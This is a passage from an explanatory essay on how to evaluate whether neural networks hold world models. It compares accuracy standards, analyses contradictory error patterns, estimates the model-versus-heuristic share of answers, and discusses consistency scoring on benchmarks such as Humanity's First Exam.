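The most lenient standard is better-than-chance accuracy. Li and colleagues mention a study that credited a language model with a world model because probes were well above chance, though far from perfect. They consider this reasonable evidence that the network was doing more than memorising superficial statistics.

The five-cell strip shows why this can be too generous. When a coin toss decides between cell 2 and cell 3, guessing whether "left, left" is legal works half the time. After a long string of random legal moves, the rule of answering "legal" only if the last two moves were both "right" does slightly better. Those moves can never end in cell 2, and they account for one in nine arrivals at cell 3, so the rule's accuracy is

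½ × 1 + ½ × 1/9 = 5/9, or about 56 percent.

A network that gets 120 of 200 questions right has almost certainly beaten chance, since a guesser would do that well only about 0.3 percent of the time. But the two-move rule would do that well about 12 percent of the time. Beating chance is a suitable standard for an early search, such as deciding which layer of a network to examine more closely.

A network should beat the best heuristic anyone can find before its predictions count as evidence that it has a model. No heuristic that uses only the last two moves can do better than 56 percent here, but heuristics that use more moves can. The tester should try hard to build a good heuristic for comparison, and report which one the network beat.

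Human performance on the same items is a suitable standard for the claim that a network understands something as people do. It also prevents a tester from holding networks to a standard that people would fail. But the human figure has to be reliable. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions, has a human baseline of 83.7 percent from only nine people, so a difference of a few points from a network's score means little. Equal scores can also come from different methods. A network could match the 80 students on the ball problem by getting 39 percent of its answers right for any reason. The match would be more convincing if the network also did better with water than with balls, as people do.

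The strictest standard is that a determined search finds no systematic failure, as in Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments. This standard is appropriate when a single error would have serious consequences, or when somebody claims that a model works throughout a range. People would fail it, because a search for human errors would find problems like the curved tube.

### Errors that contradict one another

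The pattern of errors can be more informative than their number. Suppose a network is right 90 percent of the time about which of two cities is farther north. If its errors are random, the tester can ask each question five times and build a good map from the majority answers, which will be right about 99 percent of the time.

Repeating the questions does not help if the network consistently puts Oslo north of Paris, Paris north of Rome, and Rome north of Oslo. The first two answers are correct, but no map can fit all three. Likewise, the reconstructed map of Manhattan was fairly recognisable with random errors but not with the taxi network's own errors.

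A tester can find the map that fits as many answers as possible, then examine the answers that don't fit. If they all involve Rome, the network may have a good map with one city in the wrong place. If they involve cities all over the map and persist when the questions are repeated, the network probably doesn't have a single map, though it may still have something like the labelled graph of the maze walkers. The data format may also cause errors, since dividing coordinates into thousands of bins seems to have left the orbit network with a poor map of positions.

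### When a partial model and heuristics share the work

Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with assorted heuristics, so it would be useful to know how much of a network's behaviour each explains.

One way to estimate it is to compare questions on which the model and the best heuristic agree with questions on which they conflict. Suppose that a share m of the network's answers comes from the model, a share h from the heuristic, and a share g from guessing between two options. Then

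correct answers when they agree = m + h + g/2

answers that follow the model when they conflict = m + g/2.

If the network is right 95 percent of the time when the model and the heuristic agree, it must be guessing 10 percent of the time (g), because half of its guesses are wrong. If it follows the model 70 percent of the time when the two conflict, 5 of those 70 points come from guesses. The tester could then report that the model explains about 65 percent of the answers on these questions (m) and the heuristic about 25 percent (h).

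These shares apply only to the kinds of question in the test. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to rely more on shortcuts late in the game, so one figure for the whole game would be misleading. The calculation also assumes that each answer comes from either the model or the heuristic, and that the shares are the same for both sets of questions. A network might instead add up evidence from the model and the heuristic for every answer. Researchers can check the estimate by editing the network's activations to represent a different position. If the estimate is right, roughly 65 percent of the answers should change to fit that position, apart from those that change by chance.

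### Requiring consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

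The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

Occasional, independent errors alone could produce a drop this large. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would give four correct answers in a row about 89 percent of the time, and sixteen in a row about 61 percent. The five models also scored 100 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, so they seemed able to answer every family of questions.

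A consistency score can be higher for the network with the more serious gap in its model. Suppose two networks each get 96 of 100 questions right, and the questions are grouped into 25 families of four. One network makes its four errors in four different families, so it gets 21 families completely right and scores 84 percent. The other gets every question in one family wrong and scores 96 percent. The second network looks more dependable, even though only it has failed consistently at something. The score is therefore better for deciding whether to rely on a network than for deciding whether it has a model.

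To judge whether a network has a model of its world, the tester should separate slips from errors tied to irrelevant details of the prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this by measuring how much a network's choices vary across repeated runs of the same prompt, and how much they vary when irrelevant details change. Variation between identical runs suggests slips. A failure that always comes with one particular wording or layout suggests that the network is responding to something a good model would ignore, like a network that treats two routes to the same street corner differently.

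Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure on it would look absurd. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on easy questions in general. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. A model may miscount the steaming mugs because it processed the image incorrectly, even if its representation of steam and mugs is accurate. A tester could check this by describing the same scene in words.
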